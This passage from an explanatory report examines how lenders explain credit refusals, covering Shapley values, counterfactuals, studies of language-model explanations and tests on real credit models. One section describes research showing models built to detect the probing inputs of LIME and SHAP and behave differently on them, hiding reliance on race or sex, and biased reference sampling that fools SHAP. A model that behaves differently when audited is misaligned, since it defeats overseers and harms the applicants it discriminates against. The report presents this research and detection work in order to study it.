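*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure of this kind that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. The researchers' example compares the applicant with a strong reference applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues think someone who only just qualified would be a better reference, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. One of Regulation B's methods for scorecards uses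 a benchmark similar to the one they prefer.

They also give an example in which Shapley values could mislead an applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of credit cards raise her risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the card use, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Correcting the card use alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the card figure was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Listing four reasons would solve the problem here, but not in a model with hundreds of factors.

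### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide up responsibility. It gives the applicant a set of changes that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in their 2017 paper, suggested looking for the smallest one. If *x* is her application and *f* is the system, the lender looks for another application *x*′ that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = approve

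where *d* measures how different the two applications are. Wachter and her co-authors suggested scaling each change by how much that factor normally varies between people, so that a change in income and a change in the number of missed payments are roughly comparable. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

The three-factor example has two minimal answers: a longer time in her job with either lower debt or no missed payment. Only the first gives her recourse, since she can pay off debt but can't undo a missed payment. If the missed payment is the bank's own error, though, the second answer is the useful one, because it shows her what to dispute. A lender that sends only the "closest" counterfactual chooses between these answers for her, perhaps without noticing.

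### True reasons that leave people denied

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how often explanations written by language models have the same weakness as "length of employment" in the example above. Four of its seven rule systems control access to software or data, and the other three cover eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which alone made it ineligible. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be turned down because of the home.

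An explanation passed the test if changing some of the facts it cited, without changing what the person had asked for, could reverse the decision. When several reasons each justified a refusal, the explanation had to cite at least one fact from each. In six of the seven systems, an explanation that gave only one correct reason almost never passed when more than one applied.

Arunkumar V tested whether the usual checks of correctness could identify which of 141,750 explanations written by twenty models would leave people denied even after they changed the facts in the explanation. On refusals with several reasons, checking whether the explanation gave a true reason had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Language models acting as judges did little better when he asked them whether the reasons were true, and they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two marks. When he asked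 instead whether the person would succeed by changing the facts in the explanation, the best judge scored 0.97 and the weakest 0.67.

When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest models' explanations passed 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the small open models. With four or more reasons, the strongest models' average fell to 84%. Adding a sentence asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models a lot. Asking three small models to say exactly what the person should change didn't help, and following their advice as written worked only about a fifth of the time.

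All this depended on knowing the rules exactly, so that a computer could work out every valid reason for each refusal and compare the explanation with the full list. Nobody has such a list for a model that reads a loan file and reasons in hidden states. The models in the study were also explaining someone else's rules, which they could read in the prompt in most of the tests. When Arunkumar V took the rules away from one strong open model, its rate fell from 97% to 58%. When a lender asks a model to explain the model's own unwritten reasons, the situation is closer to the test without the rules.

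US credit law doesn't require recourse, so a notice that fails this test may still be lawful. The result matters more for how a lender checks its notices, because a reviewer who asks only whether the reason is true will always approve "length of employment".

### Tests on real credit models

The most thorough public test of explanation tools for lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), from the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab. It compared commercial and free tools on models built from real US credit records. Blattner and Spiess took 3,000 people whom one model rated as having more than a 10% chance of default and treated them as rejected. Each tool had to name the four features that did most to cause each rejection.

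Most of the tools used either SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, or LIME, which tries many slightly altered versions of an application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The researchers checked the answers in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants who matched the rejected person on the four named features. If those features explained the rejection, the model should have rejected the others too. Second, they improved the four features and counted how many people the model would then approve. They also compared the tools with one another. The table gives averages for the more complex models.

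| Method | Matching applicants approved | Rejected people approved after the changes | Features two tools had in common, out of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, ranked by push towards rejection | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Four random features | 33% | 2% | not reported |

SHAP did well on the first test, and LIME was barely better than chance. But a small choice about how to use SHAP made a large difference. Some tools ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. For those tools, 15% to 24% of the matching applicants were approved.

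Even the best tools differed on about half of the features. Much of the difference came from fine distinctions, such as between 30-day and 60-day delinquencies. Agreement rose to 2.25 out of four when Blattner and Spiess grouped similar features, as a notice normally would. Because the data were real, nobody knew the true reasons for any rejection, and the researchers could show only that some tools performed better than others and better than random choice.

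Changing the four features got few people approved because each one has little effect in a model with hundreds. The researchers also asked companies for changes that might get each person approved within a year. For one complex model, the only tool that succeeded for nearly everyone (98%) proposed an average of 235 changes per person. The features in these plans differed from the reasons the same company had given for the rejection. Typically only one feature appeared in both lists, and for about a third of people, none did.

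Later research is mixed. Arunkumar V cites a 2025 paper by Cheon and colleagues, who found that standard reasons often name features that can't alter the decision. He also cites experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues in which standard reasons helped people get approved as often as counterfactuals did, but those experiments covered only the easy case, where each refusal had a single reason.

### Disagreement and manipulation

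Attribution methods also disagree outside credit. Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), compared several methods on different kinds of data and found that they often picked different top features or ranked them differently. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work, and few had a principled way to resolve them.

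Shanklin and colleagues show that measures of an explanation's faithfulness also conflict, so they may not settle such disagreements. One common measure keeps the named factors, neutralises the rest and checks whether the result stays the same. Another neutralises the named factors and checks whether the result changes. In the three-factor example, "time in job" passes the first test, because a short time in the job is enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because the system still refuses the applicant when that factor is neutralised, while "time in job and debt" passes both tests.

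An explanation of a credit refusal can claim that a factor was enough to cause it, that the refusal would not have happened without the factor, or that the factor contributed more than any other. Each claim needs its own test, so no single measure is right for all three. Regulation B doesn't specify which kind of claim a "principal reason" has to support. A lender could at least decide which claim it is making and test that one.

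A dishonest lender could design a model to fool these tools, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both tools query a model about artificial people, whose details often don't fit together. The team built models that could recognise these artificial cases and ignore race and sex when deciding them, while still deciding about real people by race or sex. The explanations then often ranked a harmless factor first. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

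Carmichael and Scheirer later developed ways to detect a model that behaves differently on artificial inputs, in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023). *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), by Gabriel Laberge and colleagues, describes an attack that leaves the model unchanged. The company instead selects the reference people so that a sensitive factor seems less important. This is possible because the explanation depends on who is used for comparison. In the three-factor example, a different reference applicant removed the missed payment from the explanation entirely.

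A lender may not need to cheat to produce an explanation that suits it. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations leave so many choices open that a company in a dispute can pick whichever defensible explanation favours it. A regulator could reduce this freedom by making lenders choose their method and reference applicants before they know who will complain.

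### What legal experts thought of the explanations

Lawyers who saw the output of these tools weren't very impressed. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of a hypothetical loan refusal to experts on European data protection law, who answered as if they were the bank's legal adviser. Nine experts completed the questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews, which is too few to establish what the profession as a whole believes.

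All nine saw a SHAP chart showing which factors mattered across all applicants, and they generally found it unhelpful because it didn't concern the customer's own case. Eight also saw a SHAP chart for the individual refusal. They were split on whether it would let the customer contest the decision, and several found the graphics confusing.

Six experts saw counterfactuals from a tool called DiCE, which lists similar applications that the model would approve. A small majority thought these would help the customer contest the refusal, but most didn't think they would let her check whether it was lawful and fair. One said the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but didn't help with assessing the risk of discrimination. Only four people saw LORE, which gives the rule behind the refusal and another rule that would lead to approval. Their opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to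 clearer than the rest.

The experts wanted plain text alongside the charts, and some wanted a justification as well as a description. A lender can show by testing that €200 more a month would have changed the result, but not that the cutoff is sensible. The study predates *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation. The experts' doubts about checking lawfulness are a reason to treat that suggestion with caution. State and colleagues also designed the study on the assumption that the bank's explanations were truthful, which an applicant can't take for granted.

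### When the input is a letter

An application in a table is already divided into factors, but when the application is a letter, the lender has to choose the factors. That choice affects the test's result even if the system stays the same. If the lender in the three-factor example treated debt and the missed payment as one factor called "credit record", that factor and time in job would get 1/2 each, and time in job would no longer be the clear main reason.

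Changing one thing at a time is also harder. The gap in the loan applicant's pay appears in her statements as missing income, in every later balance, and in the letter that explains it. If the lender adds the missing pay but keeps the letter, the letter will explain a gap that no longer exists. The model might then decline the application because the documents contradict each other, which wouldn't show why it declined the original. A fair test has to change the pay, the balances and the letter together. Removing only the letter is a different test, because the model may treat an unexplained gap as worse than an explained one.

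To test whether her English affected the decision, someone has to rewrite the letter in better English without changing what it says. A second language model could do this in seconds, but it might also make her sound more confident or tone down the remark about the probation period. The lender can check for this with rewrites that change the wording but keep the English at the same level. If these rewrites change the decision as often as the ones in better English do, the quality of her English probably isn't the reason.

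The way an input is altered affects what a test shows. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), researchers at the bank BNY, asked eight models to rate how risky certain prompts were and to name the features that had most influenced the rating. Replacing the top feature with something very different changed the rating about 71% of the time. Replacing it with another expression of the same kind of risk still changed the rating 31% of the time. Many of these changes may have been small, because a one-point move on a five-point scale counted as a change. But a lender that reworded a letter and saw a new result could easily misidentify the reason.

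The same team had the models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and name the three client details that mattered most. In 58% of the answers, changing a detail the model had not named altered the choice more often than changing the least influential of the three it had named. Each client profile had 18 labelled fields, so it was easier to test than a loan file made up of documents would be. A lender could still use the model's stated reasons as a list of things to test.

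#### Random variation between runs

A language model may give different answers to the same file, so a decision that changes after the application is edited may have changed by chance. Suppose the model declines the original application 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time once a gap in it is filled. The gap clearly affects the decision, but a lender that ran each version once would see "decline" turn into "approve" only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4) and would otherwise miss the effect.

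Running each version 10 times isn't enough either. The estimated difference of 30 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 36 points, and reducing that margin to 11 points takes around 100 runs of each version. Pawar and colleagues ran each altered input three times, which is reasonable for averages over many clients but too few to explain a single decision.

Calculating exact Shapley values for six factors requires 2⁶ = 64 versions of the file. At 100 runs each, that makes 6,400 runs, or 64 million tokens of reading for a 10,000-token file. To reduce the number of runs, a lender could test only the most likely combinations, or use the probability the model gives to "approve" if the developer makes it available. It could also turn off the randomness, but if the original decision was partly random, it would then be explaining a slightly different system.

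Randomness also means that the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the gap raised her chance of refusal from 60% to 90%, but not that filling it in would have got her approved. Few applicants would expect to hear that their loan had depended on chance. Shapley values work just as well on chances as on decisions.

### Testing the loan application

Ignoring randomness, suppose the model declines the loan applicant if she has either the gap in pay or the lower salary, but only when the letter's English is poor. The lender tests the two obvious factors, pay gap and salary, without changing the letter's English. Changing either factor alone doesn't alter the decision, but changing both leads to approval. Each factor therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the lender writes "gap in employment; income".

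Every test behind that notice was accurate. But if the lender had included her English as a third factor, English would have received a 2/3 share and the other two factors 1/6 each. Correcting the English alone would have got her approved. Repeating the same tests wouldn't have revealed the effect of her English.

A longer list of factors would help, and the lender can build one by asking a separate model to suggest details worth changing, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did with synthetic loan applications. The list should also include features the lender hopes are irrelevant, such as writing style and signs of religion or national origin, because a person reading the file is least likely to name them.

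Some of these tests are easier to run on many applications at once. A lender, or a regulator with access to the same version of the model, could improve the English in the letters from 1,000 old files, rerun the files, and compare the approval rates. That would show whether English affects the model's decisions in general, but the lender would still have to rerun this applicant's file before writing to her, to find out whether it affected the decision about her.
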